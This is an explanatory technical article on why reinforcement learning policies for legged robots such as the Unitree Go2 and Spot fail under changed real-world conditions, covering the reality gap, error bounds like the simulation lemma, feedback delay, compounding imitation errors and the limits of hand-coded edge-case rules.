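# Why reinforcement learning policies fail when real-world conditions change, and why hand-coding edge cases does not scale

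## Policies, simulators, perturbations and edge cases

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trying actions, receiving a numerical score for the results, and adjusting itself to score higher. In robotics this produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. Several makers of four-legged robots now use such policies for walking. Most of the learning happens in computer simulation, and no simulation matches the physical world exactly. Engineers therefore need to know how a policy behaves where the two differ, and whether they can write ordinary code for the cases it gets wrong.

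In *Simulation Distillation*, Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, on a slippery ramp made of two panels tilted at 3.0° and 5.7°. They covered the panels with Teflon and wrapped the robot's feet in thermoplastic to imitate a wet ramp. The robot's controller was trained in a simulator where the friction coefficient (the grip between foot and floor) varied between 0.2 and 1.2. Teflon usually falls below that range. The controller wrongly predicted that the robot's feet would hold, and in fifteen attempts at three walking speeds, the robot never covered the required 1.82 metres. With 35.7 minutes of data from the real ramp, it crossed in 14 of 15 attempts.

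That controller used a planner to choose among the predicted results of possible actions, rather than acting directly from a policy. The team first trained an expert policy with reinforcement learning in simulation, then trained a second network on simulated runs to make those predictions. A simpler network that only copied the expert's actions crossed the ramp 3 times out of 15.

The Teflon is a perturbation, a change to the robot or its surroundings relative to training. The difference between the robot's grip in training and its grip with the Teflon is a distribution shift. Roboticists call the difference between the simulated and real environments the reality gap. They call the resulting difference in the same policy's score the performance gap. An edge case is a rare situation, or a rare combination of ordinary conditions, in which normal behaviour fails.

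### The learning loop

Training repeats a short cycle. The simulator supplies an observation, which for the Go2 includes its joint angles and speeds, the motion of its body, the direction of gravity and a height map of the nearby ground. The policy outputs an action, here a target position for each of twelve joints. The simulator then computes what happens next and returns a reward, which is a single number. Levy and colleagues rewarded matching the commanded speed and penalized tilting, bouncing and straining the motors. After a batch of these steps, the algorithm compares how each action turned out with the average result from that situation, then changes the network's weights to make better-than-average actions more likely.

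The standard description of this cycle is a Markov decision process, or MDP, written $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, R, \gamma)$. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states of the robot and its surroundings, and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. $R$ assigns the reward, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts rewards that arrive later. "Markov" means that the present state holds everything relevant to the future, so the past adds nothing. The return is the total discounted reward in an episode, and training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return:

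$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the last step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and fifty steps a second, a reward two seconds away counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over everything that happens in training, weighted by how often it happens, so a surface that never appears in the simulator has no weight.

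Real robots do not observe the full state. The Go2, for example, has no friction sensor and can only infer friction from how its feet move. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, accounts for this by adding a set of observations $\mathcal{O}$ and a rule $O(o_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$ for how likely each observation is in each state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo et al., 2024), a survey of real-world results, describes this as the usual model for robot problems. One observation is no longer enough for a good decision, so the policy should use the history $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. It can compress that history into a belief, $b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid h_t)$, which is the probability of each state given the history. On a ramp, the belief that the floor is slippery should rise each time a foot slides. But if the model includes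 no friction below 0.2, the belief will always give a friction of 0.05 zero probability, however often the robot slips.

### Why policies learn in simulators and then stop learning

Policies are trained in simulation mainly because they need so much practice. Levy and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated robots in parallel and collected about 490 million steps to train their expert. At fifty steps a second, one real robot would need almost four months of continuous walking to match that, and it would spend much of the early part falling over, whereas falls in simulation do no damage. Simulation has also become much faster. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026), a long monograph on the field, reports that simulators running on graphics chips can train a four-legged walking policy in minutes. The simulator also provides data that a real robot cannot measure, such as the exact force on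 each foot, and many reward formulas depend on such data.

Engineers usually freeze a policy's weights after training, partly so that its test results still apply when it is in use. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* describes the release process for Spot, its four-legged inspection robot. The company trains a policy on over a million simulations, then checks that it improves on the target scenarios without getting worse on hundreds of others. The policy next goes to an internal fleet that walks for more than 2,000 hours a week. If the policy kept learning in a customer's factory, its weights would soon differ from the ones the company tested. When a robot falls, engineers recreate the fall in simulation if they can, retrain the policy, and release a new frozen version.

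Training on the hardware can also make a policy worse. Levy and colleagues used two standard reinforcement learning methods to continue training, on real data, the network that had crossed the Teflon ramp in 3 of 15 attempts. After the same 35.7 minutes, neither version crossed once. On a second course, one of the two methods made the robot so unstable that the team could not evaluate it.

### Wrong values, random variation and missing effects

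People use "uncertainty" for several different problems, which need different fixes. Sometimes the simulator includes the right quantity, such as friction or the mass of the robot's body, but gives it the wrong value. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of these quantities are hard to measure and change over time. Better measurement helps, and so does tuning the simulator against recordings from the robot. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) used this kind of tuning for values that were hard to measure on Spot. In contrast to the Go2's failure, the resulting policies ran at over 5.2 metres a second and coped with slippery surfaces.

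Some conditions vary randomly, such as the noise in a joint sensor or the grip of different floor tiles, and have no single correct value to find. A designer who knows the form of the variation can draw samples from it during training, so that the policy encounters the whole range.

"Unmodelled uncertainty" refers to effects that the simulator leaves out. Levy and colleagues also sent the Go2 across two overlapping pads of memory foam, each 5 centimetres thick, after training it in a simulator that did not model this kind of soft ground. Adjusting friction or mass in the simulator cannot make a rigid floor behave like foam. Aljalbout and colleagues list wear and temperature as commonly neglected effects. They add that simulators rarely model batteries, although a drop in battery voltage lowers the force that the motors can deliver.

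An omission from a simulator can do less harm than a wrong number in it. With no real-world data, the Go2 crossed the foam in 5 of 15 attempts and the Teflon in none of 15. The two courses differ in other ways, so these results don't rank the two kinds of error, but they show that the size of a mismatch matters as well as its kind. About half an hour of real data fixed both problems, bringing the foam result to 15 out of 15.

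The categories also overlap. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators often represent uneven floors as simple independent noise, which loses the patterns in space and time. Because water collects in puddles, a robot that has just slipped is more likely to slip on its next step, but a policy trained on independent noise has never practised with correlated slips.

### Robust and adaptive policies

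A robust policy performs acceptably across a range of conditions without identifying which one it is in. It might take short, flat steps on every ramp, even though this makes it somewhat slower on dry concrete. An adaptive policy infers the current conditions from recent experience and changes its behaviour to suit them. For example, it strides normally until a foot slides, then shortens its steps.

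A frozen policy can still adapt if its network receives the last half-second of observations and actions as input, because its behaviour can change with that history while its weights stay fixed. Many walking policies work this way. But the Go2's predictive network also took in half a second of history, and it still failed on every Teflon run until the team retrained part of it. Robustness has limits too, as *Physical AI* points out for classical control theory, where a guarantee covers only the uncertainty that an engineer has identified and bounded in advance.

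### What hand-coding looks like

Hand-coding means that engineers write explicit conditions and responses into the robot's software before it goes to work. For a robot that walks around a factory reading gauges, a very small version might be:

1. If someone presses the stop button, sit down.
2. If the battery is below 20 per cent, walk to the charger.
3. If a person is within one metre, stand still.
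4. If the feet have slipped three times in ten seconds, back off the ramp.
5. If a foot has just slipped, shorten the stride.
6. If the ground slopes more than five degrees, halve the speed.
7. If something blocks the path and there is another route, take it.
8. If something blocks the path and there is no other route, call an operator.
9. If there is an unread gauge in view, stop and photograph it.
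10. Otherwise, walk to the next gauge.

The program runs down the list many times a second and carries out the first line whose condition holds. Each line is sensible, but if the battery drops below 20 per cent halfway down a wet ramp, line 2 sends the robot to the charger at full speed and the program never reaches the lines about slipping. An engineer can move line 2 further down, but then a robot that keeps slipping may run its battery flat on the ramp.

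Larger systems need more structure than a list. A finite-state machine divides behaviour into modes, such as walking, backing off and charging, and events switch the robot between them. Ögren and Sprague (2022), in *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems*, identify its weakness as the need for each mode's code to name the modes that can follow it, so $N$ modes allow up to $N^2$ transitions.

A behaviour tree arranges the same behaviours as branches, each of which can be written without reference to what the others do. Every branch reports success, failure or "still running" to the one above it. A "sequence" runs its branches in order and stops if one fails, while a "fallback" tries them in order until one succeeds. The program continually re-checks the tree from the top, so an urgent branch can interrupt a less urgent one.

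Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*, built a controller of each kind for a mobile robot that picks up and delivers objects. They then made changes such as having it recharge whenever its battery ran low. Adding a behaviour to the tree took the same effort whatever the tree's size. In a state machine that could recover from faults, the effort grew with the number of states and transitions. The robot behaved the same under either design, and industry still preferred state machines, which are older and more familiar. Behaviour trees are also widely used in Nav2, a navigation package for the open-source robot software ROS 2, as *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning* (2026) notes. A tree makes a new rule easier to insert, but somebody still has to think of the rule and write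 actions that work in the conditions it covers, such as backing off a ramp when it is wet.

### Two claims, and a caution about the evidence

Roboticists often make two claims together: that trained policies break when conditions change, and that listing the exceptions in code is impractical.

The Go2 supports the first claim, and so does everyday experience at Boston Dynamics, where an engineer told Popular Science's *Watch Spot the robot dog nail a triple backflip* that a behaviour that succeeds in simulation "never works the first time" on the robot. Yet the company also reports that Spot has fallen less often, even on extremely slick floors, since it added a learned policy. This is a manufacturer's account of its own product, but Tang and colleagues also count four-legged walking among the mature uses of reinforcement learning. According to *Physical AI*, walking policies trained wholly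 in simulation now transfer routinely, while handling objects remains harder. The claim therefore needs to include how much performance a policy loses, on which task, and under which change.

Boston Dynamics encountered the difficulty of hand-coding edge cases with Spot's earlier controller, which weighed dozens of possible step plans at once and picked the best using a scoring function designed by engineers. Changing that function to fix one kind of fall risked making the robot perform worse in other situations. *Physical AI* calls it impractical to engineer each manipulation skill separately, because open environments present an unbounded variety of objects and tasks. Deepak Pathak of Carnegie Mellon University, who co-founded the robot-learning company Skild AI, told Communications of the ACM in *Robot, Teach Thyself!* that conventionally programmed systems "tend to be fragile and unadaptable".

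The Robot Report describes a heated debate between those who want more training data and those who would rely on "good old-fashioned engineering". Spot's earlier controller supports the engineering approach, since the robot walked for hundreds of hours between falls on average. Boston Dynamics also kept this model-based controller and added a learned policy on top of it.

Much of the recent evidence on robots that handle objects comes from imitation learning, in which a network copies recorded demonstrations, usually from people steering the robot by remote control. It needs no reward or trial and error. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, call this the dominant approach for general-purpose manipulation. *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026) likewise finds that most vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that turn camera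 images and a written instruction into robot movements, still learn mainly by imitation.

Reinforcement learning is often used later, to refine a policy already trained on demonstrations. Xu and colleagues froze a VLA and trained a small additional network by trial and error on a real robot, which raised success on a difficult screw-insertion task from 20 to 65 per cent. Such a system can fail because the demonstrations never covered a situation, because the reward favoured a fragile technique, or both. When a VLA drops a cup under unfamiliar lighting, the failure is evidence about learned policies in general, but about reinforcement learning only if training on reward shaped the behaviour that failed.

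## How real conditions differ from training and how feedback magnifies the difference

A walking robot repeatedly reads its sensors, runs its policy and sends commands to its motors, and the resulting movement changes what the sensors read next. Kyle Morgenstein, a robotics researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, said in a webinar for the company Humanoid that policies usually run at around 50 cycles a second. A simulator has to imitate every stage of this cycle, and errors can enter at any of them. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) groups these errors by the parts of a Markov decision process: observation, action, transition and reward.

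### One control cycle, from sensor to motor

A real robot has to estimate quantities such as its forward speed, which a policy needs in order to match a commanded speed. According to Morgenstein, many Unitree robots lack a good estimate of their forward speed.

Real readings are also noisy. Many simulators add random noise with a fixed spread, drawn afresh for each reading. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that real noise varies with motion, temperature and lighting, and that errors close together in time tend to be similar. Averaging 25 readings cuts independent noise to a fifth of its size but does not reduce an offset that all 25 share. If a joint sensor warms up and reads half a degree high for an hour, the policy acts on the wrong angle throughout. For force and touch sensors, *Physical AI* also recommends checks for saturation, dropped frames and hysteresis, where a reading depends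 on what the sensor measured earlier.

Timing causes errors even when every reading is correct. *Physical AI* describes a camera-based touch sensor that takes 60 frames a second, so a slip lasting five milliseconds can fall between two frames. Messages between the robot's computers can also arrive late or get lost. Some robots gradually slow to a stop when messages are lost, a response that Aljalbout and colleagues say simulators almost never include. Da and colleagues note that most simulators carry out commands instantly, whereas real machinery takes time to respond.

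For most walking robots, the policy's command is a target angle for each joint. A separate controller in the motor's own electronics turns it into torque, or twisting force:

$$\text{torque} = K_p\,(q^{*} - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}$$

Here $q$ is the joint's current angle, $\dot q$ its speed and $q^{*}$ the target, while $K_p$ and $K_d$ set the strength of the response. The formula describes a damped spring that pulls the joint towards its target. According to Morgenstein, this inner loop runs thousands to tens of thousands of times a second, so it can make a hundred or more corrections between two decisions by the policy. The loop smooths out jitter from effects the simulator left out, such as friction in the joints. A policy that commands torque directly loses some of this smoothing.

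The motor then has to produce the torque. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) describes motors as low-pass filters, which follow slow changes in a command well but delay and flatten fast ones. Most simulators leave out this lag. They also tend to omit backlash, the play between gear teeth. When a motor reverses, as leg motors do with every stride, it turns through a small gap before the joint moves. The firmware may add its own filters and current limits, and manufacturers often restrict access to it, so engineers cannot always find out what to simulate.

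Battery voltage drops most when the robot accelerates hard, for example to catch itself after a stumble, and this weakens the motors when the robot needs them. The voltage also depends on the battery's temperature, age and recent use. A policy that passed its tests on a fresh battery may therefore have to work with weaker motors late in a shift.

To save computing time, simulators usually treat contact, such as a foot on the ground or a gripper on an object, as happening at a few points, and they calculate friction with a simplified rule. Real materials deform, and their friction changes with sliding speed. A contact can also switch abruptly between sticking, slipping and separating, so a small error in the calculated force can change whether a foot holds. Aljalbout and colleagues regard contact as a key source of error, particularly for robots that handle objects, where it can produce grasps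 that are stable only in simulation. A simulator also advances in small time steps, and its rounding and approximation errors build up over a long task. Wear loosens a robot's gears and alters the stiffness of its parts, so a simulator matched to a new robot will describe it less well after a year of work.

The scene and the task can differ too. Simulated rooms tend to be tidy, with simplified shapes. Simulated people usually follow set paths and have a few basic reactions, which a policy may come to rely on. If simulated pedestrians always step aside, heading straight at them brings no penalty in training. Engineers often add safety features to the real robot, such as virtual walls it may not cross, and the policy will have had no practice with these if the simulator lacked them.

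A mistake in the reward usually causes harm during training, because a frozen policy does not usually calculate rewards after deployment. Da and colleagues observe that designers often base the reward on what the simulator can show them, and so miss cases that occur only in reality. If the simulator does not model motor temperature, for instance, nothing penalizes a gait that overheats the motors. A controller that plans as it runs does need the reward after deployment, but many reward formulas use measurements that are available only in simulation. Changes to the reward can also compensate for errors from other sources. According to *Towards bridging the gap* (2025), which covers several kinds of legged robot, engineers often adjust the reward repeatedly to make up for discrepancies they see on the hardware, with no clear procedure for doing so.

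### The reality gap and the performance gap

Aljalbout and colleagues define the reality gap mainly through two quantities. The dynamics gap compares what the simulator predicts will happen next with what does happen:

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{real}}\Big[D\big(P_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,P_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\Big]$$

The perception gap does the same for sensor readings:

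$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \text{real}}\Big[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is any measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Both formulas average over states that occur in the real environment, so errors count more in states the robot encounters more often.

The performance gap belongs to a particular policy $\pi$, with $J$ again standing for expected return:

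$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|$$

A small performance gap is good only if the return is also high, because a robot that falls over immediately in both simulation and the real world has a gap of almost zero. The absolute value also doesn't show where the policy did better. Da and colleagues use a signed gap, which is positive when the policy did better in simulation.

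The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large. Suppose a simulator gives a floor a friction coefficient of 0.8, but the real value is 0.6. A robot taking short, flat steps might need only 0.3 to avoid slipping, so it would earn much the same return on both floors. A robot that sprints and turns sharply might need 0.7, so it would slip only on the real floor. Simulator errors also do no harm in situations that a policy never enters, so a poor model of stairs makes no difference to a robot that stays on one level.

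Aljalbout and colleagues say that an exact copy of reality is neither achievable nor necessary. *Towards bridging the gap* is stricter, saying that controllers perform the same on the real robot as in simulation only if the simulator models the robot and its motors accurately. The two positions are closer than they sound because they set different standards. Energy use depends directly on losses in the motors and gears, so matching the simulated figure requires an accurate motor model, whereas a robot can stay upright despite much more modeling error.

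### How one-step errors add up

Errors in a control loop can grow because each action affects the next observation. Suppose a robot's motors deliver slightly less torque than they did in simulation. The robot then leans a little further than it did in training, and the policy has to act from a posture that was rare in its training data. Its next action may suit that posture less well, which moves the robot even further from the states covered in training.

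A result called the simulation lemma puts a limit on how much this can cost. Take a fixed policy, and let $V(s)$ be its expected return from state $s$ in reality and $\hat V(s)$ its expected return from the same state in the simulator. Assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are the same in both. Write $P(s' \mid s)$ for the real probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under this policy, and $\hat P(s' \mid s)$ for the simulated one. Each value equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

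$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,V(s'), \qquad \hat V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s)\,\hat V(s')$$

Subtracting one from the other removes the reward. Some rearrangement then gives

$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\big[V(s') - \hat V(s')\big] + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[P(s' \mid s) - \hat P(s' \mid s)\big]\hat V(s')$$

The sum on the left carries over the differences in later states. If $\Delta$ is the largest difference in any state, this part is at most $\gamma\Delta$. The sum on the right is the new error from the present step. Let $d$ be the largest total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities in any state, meaning the most by which they can disagree about the chance of any event. Since $\hat V$ always lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, moving a probability of $d$ from the best outcome to the worst changes the average by at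 most $d/(1-\gamma)$. Therefore

$$\Delta \le \gamma\Delta + \frac{\gamma d}{1-\gamma} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma d}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter to the return. It appears twice because an error can occur at any of those steps and then affect all the steps after it. An error in the reward alone is less serious because it does not change which states the robot visits. If the simulated reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ at each step, the return is wrong by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

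With $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible return is 100. If $d = 0.005$, the simulator's probability for any next event is off by at most half a percentage point, yet the lemma's upper bound on the difference in return is 49.5.

That figure is a ceiling, and it gives no forecast of what a particular robot will lose. It isn't even the lowest ceiling. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved that, with identical rewards, the difference is at most

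$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-d)}$$

which comes to 33.1 in this example. They also constructed a case that reaches the limit exactly. In robot terms, imagine that the simulated robot walks forever and earns 1 at every step, while the real one has a 0.5 per cent chance at each step of falling and never getting up. Its expected return is 66.9 instead of 100. The standard lemma gives a larger loss because its derivation in effect lets the robot fall again after it has already fallen. For larger errors the standard limit exceeds the whole available return:

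| Per-step error $d$ | Standard limit on the difference | Limit from Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.005 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.01 | 99.0 | 49.7 |
| 0.02 | 198.0 | 66.4 |

At fifty steps a second, a 0.5 per cent chance of falling per step means a fall about every four seconds, so a simulator can be very poor even if its error per step seems tiny. A robot that can get up again, or whose errors mostly have mild consequences, will lose much less than the limit.

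These limits compare one policy in two environments. Lobel and Parr compare two policies in the real environment, and show that the best policy for the simulator can fall short of the best policy for reality by up to twice the limit. The gap can be this large because simulated performance may be too high for the first policy and too low for the second.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves the lemma by writing the difference in return as a discounted sum of one-step prediction errors. Repeatedly substituting the equation above into itself gives this sum, taken over the states that the policy visits in reality. An error adds to the sum only if the robot reaches the state where it occurs and the predicted next state differs in value from the real one. This is why the wrong friction in the earlier example did not hurt the performance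 of the robot with short steps.

However, total variation is a weak measure for robots because it captures only how much two predictions overlap and ignores how far apart they are. If a simulator predicts with certainty that a foot will land at one point, and it always lands a tenth of a millimetre away, there is no overlap and $d$ equals 1. The lemma then gives no useful limit, although the error may be harmless. That depends on whether the physics and the controller shrink the error or enlarge it.

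### A delay on an unstable robot

Small errors grow quickly when a stick is balanced upright. For a small lean $\theta$, gravity produces an angular acceleration of $(g/l)\,\theta$, where $g$ is 9.8 metres per second squared and $l$ is the distance from the pivot to a weight at the top. Once the stick begins to topple, its lean grows in proportion to $e^{pt}$ unless corrected, with $p = \sqrt{g/l}$. For a length of 1 metre, $p$ is about 3.1 per second, so the lean grows by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, every 0.32 seconds.

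If the controller responds 100 milliseconds late, the lean grows by a factor of $e^{0.31}$, or about 37 per cent, before any correction begins. The lean of a stick starting from rest grows by only about 5 per cent in the same time. Suppose a policy trained in a simulator with no delay now receives readings that are 100 milliseconds old. While the stick is toppling, the measured lean is about 27 per cent smaller than the real one, so the policy tends to push too gently. As the stick comes back up, the readings still show the earlier, larger lean, so the policy pushes too hard, and the stick can swing past upright and start falling the other way.

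A better policy can only partly compensate for a known delay. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) shows that when a person balances a stick on one hand with a delay of $\tau$ seconds, any controller must amplify some sensor noise by a factor of at least $e^{p\tau}$. For a one-metre stick, that factor is 1.37 at 100 milliseconds and about 2.6 at 300 milliseconds, which the paper gives as a typical delay for a person relying on sight. Shorter sticks fall faster and are harder to balance. The lean of a half-metre stick grows by 56 per cent during a delay of 100 milliseconds.

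Reducing the amplification at one frequency raises it at another, which Leong and Doyle compare to pressing down on a waterbed. They found that the sensor's position can matter even more than the stick's length. If the controller measures only a point halfway up the one-metre stick, and the delay is 100 milliseconds, their formula gives a worst-case amplification of about eight times. Moving a sensor may therefore make the policy's task harder, even if the sensor's readings are just as accurate.

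The University of Waterloo's *Inverted Pendulum with Delayed Feedback* describes a physical experiment in which a controller balanced a pendulum by moving its base. The control law was guaranteed to work with no delay, and it kept the pendulum upright for delays of up to about 62 milliseconds. That limit applies to one pendulum and one control law, but a policy running at 50 cycles a second makes only about three decisions in that time. Delays from sensing, communication, computing and the motors all count towards the total.

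### When feedback shrinks errors

Many robots do not behave like a stick on a hand. A simple model covers both cases. Let $e_t$ be the robot's distance from its intended path at step $t$. At each step, the robot and its controller multiply the existing error by $a$, and the mismatch with the simulator adds a fresh error $b$:

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + b$$

Suppose the simulator is equally wrong in three cases, with $b$ equal to 1 millimetre in each. If $a = 0.9$, each step removes a tenth of the existing error, and the total never exceeds 10 millimetres however long the robot runs. If $a = 1$, the error reaches 100 millimetres after 100 steps. The lean of an uncorrected one-metre stick grows by a factor of about 1.065 every 20 milliseconds. With $a = 1.065$, the formula gives an error of more than 8 metres after 100 steps, so the robot would have fallen long before then.

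This largely explains why some tasks transfer well from imperfect simulators. When a robot arm moves through free space, its low-level controller keeps driving the joints towards their targets, so a small error in the arm's simulated mass shifts its path slightly, and the deviation does not grow. Aljalbout and colleagues report that making this controller faster can improve transfer, because it responds sooner to disturbances that the simulator left out. Transfer can also work for machines that are unstable by themselves. A racing drone would tumble within moments without constant correction, yet policies trained in simulation have beaten human champions at drone racing.

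Legged robots are somewhere between the arm and the stick. Morgenstein says the standard training recipe now works on practically any four-legged robot, but two-legged robots trained with it often show what he calls "Drunken Robot Syndrome", taking many small, hesitant steps to stay upright. He suggests the heavy penalty for falling in training encourages this. A two-legged robot also has a taller body over a smaller base, so it is more like the balanced stick and has less room for late or weak corrections.

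The value of $a$ depends on the robot, the policy and the surroundings together. A policy that makes strong corrections may keep $a$ below 1 in the simulator but push it above 1 on a robot with slower motors, so a loop that was stable in training may become unstable in use.

### Compounding errors when a policy copies an expert

Imitation learning has a closely related problem. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) studies policies that learn by copying an expert's recorded actions. The expert rarely makes mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one. Once the policy makes a small mistake, it can end up in a situation that the expert never demonstrated, where it is more likely to make another.

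They proved that the resulting extra cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy chooses a different action from the expert with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the expert visits. A mistake can happen at any step and spoil every step after it, so the extra cost is at most $T^2\epsilon$. A ten-second task at 50 cycles a second has 500 steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the policy would make half a mistake on average if it stayed on the expert's path, but the limit on its extra cost is 250 out of a possible 500. The simulation lemma has the same form, with $1/(1-\gamma)$ in place of $T$, but it covers a fixed policy and differences between the world and the model of it, rather than differences between the policy and an expert.

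For robots, error can grow faster than the square of the task's length. The squared bound counts an action as either matching the expert's or not, and a neural network almost never copies a joint angle exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) measured error by distance instead in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. They proved that the error of a smooth, deterministic policy can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system is stable and the expert is simple. This can happen because the recordings fit two possible systems, and copying the expert's corrections closely enough for one system destabilizes the other.

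In their simulated test of such a system, ordinary copying built up large errors. Sending no commands led to larger errors at first, but these did not accumulate because the system was stable without control, and doing nothing ended with smaller errors than every learned policy. Having the policy commit to several actions at a time reduced the problem, and their theoretical analysis showed that more varied demonstrations did too. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. However, Simchowitz and colleagues showed that if the physical system may itself be unstable, no learning method can rule out exponential error growth using recordings alone.

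A more direct remedy is to let the policy practise, as in DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner runs its own policy, an expert labels the situations it reaches with the correct actions, and the learner trains again on all the data so far. If the policy then has an error rate of $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, and each mistake adds at most $u$ to the total cost, the extra cost over a task of $T$ steps is at most $uT\epsilon$. When the expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. When mistakes are irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before.

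A reinforcement learning policy trains on the results of its own actions, so it usually practises recovering from thousands of its own mistakes. When a simulated robot stumbles, for example, it must choose its next action while off balance, and the reward favours actions that keep it on its feet. This practice gives the policy an advantage over one trained only on a competent expert's actions.

But the policy has practised those recoveries under the simulator's physics. On a different floor it reaches different situations, where its error rate may be higher than any it had in training. The consequences of a mistake can also change. A quick sideways step that keeps a robot upright on concrete may make it fall on ice, so the value of $u$ from training no longer applies. On the Teflon ramp, the Go2 had less grip than in almost all of its practice, and a recovery that depended on pushing hard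 against the floor would have made the slip worse.

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a similar problem for policies trained on a model learned from data. In their helicopter example, the data came from flights close to the desired path, so the model was accurate there and poor elsewhere. A policy optimized on that model could fly into the poorly modelled regions, and optimization might even favour those regions if the model made them look better than they were. Their upper bound on the lost performance grows with the ratio between how often the new policy visits a situation and how often that situation appears in the data. If steep banking makes up a thousandth of the data and a tenth of the new policy's flying time, the ratio is 100. If the data contain no steep banking, the bound is infinite.

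Their solution was to run each new policy on the real system, add the results to the data, and refit the model before computing the next policy. Boston Dynamics uses a similar loop to retrain Spot after real falls.

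## Why maximising reward leaves little margin for error

A simulator's errors can make a policy look better or worse than it is. Training compares a huge number of behaviours and keeps those with the highest return in simulation, so it favours behaviours whose return the simulator overestimates.

### The ledge and the detour

Suppose a robot has to reach a gauge on the far side of a loading dock. A short route takes 10 steps along an unfenced edge, and a detour takes 14 steps well away from it. The robot loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall. In a simulator where the robot never slips, the short route scores −10 and the detour −14, so the robot learns to take the short route.

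On the real floor, let the robot slip over the edge with probability $p$ at each step of the short route, and never on the detour. It then has a $(1-p)^{10}$ chance of getting across. To keep the sum simple, charge it for all ten steps even if it falls on the way. The expected return of the ledge route is

$$J_{\text{ledge}} = -10 - 100\left[1 - (1-p)^{10}\right]$$

The two routes have the same expected reward when the chance of a fall is 4 per cent, which corresponds to a slip rate of about 0.4 per cent per step.

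| Slip rate per step | Chance of a fall | Ledge | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10 | −14 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | −11.0 | −14 |
| 0.4% | 3.9% | −13.9 | −14 |
| 1% | 9.6% | −19.6 | −14 |
| 5% | 40.1% | −50.1 | −14 |

At a slip rate of 5 per cent, the robot scores 36 points less on the ledge than on the other route, whereas in simulation it scored only 4 points more. The simulated score of −10 does not reflect this risk, because that simulator contains no slipping. Small errors in the slip rate do little harm when the two routes are nearly tied. If the simulator has a slip rate of 0.3 per cent and the real rate is 0.5 per cent, training still picks the wrong route, but the robot loses less than 1 point. Training on a range of slip rates, or on the worst of them, can change which route the robot chooses, as a later section shows.

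### Why the winning policy tends to be overrated

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect the simulation optimization bias. They consider training on $n$ simulated versions of a robot, with masses, friction and similar values drawn at random. Let $J(\theta)$ be the true average return of a policy with weights $\theta$ over all possible versions, and $\hat J_n(\theta)$ its average over the $n$ versions in training. Then

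$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\theta} \hat J_n(\theta)\right] \ge \max_{\theta} J(\theta)$$

In any set of policy versions, the top score is at least as high as the score of the truly best version. That version's score equals its true value on average, so the top score must average at least that value.

Suppose many policies all have a true value of −14, and the simulator's estimate of each has an independent random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Among ten policies, the one with the highest estimate will appear about 3.1 points better than it is, on average. Among a thousand, it will appear about 6.5 points better. Searching through more policies therefore produces a larger overestimate.

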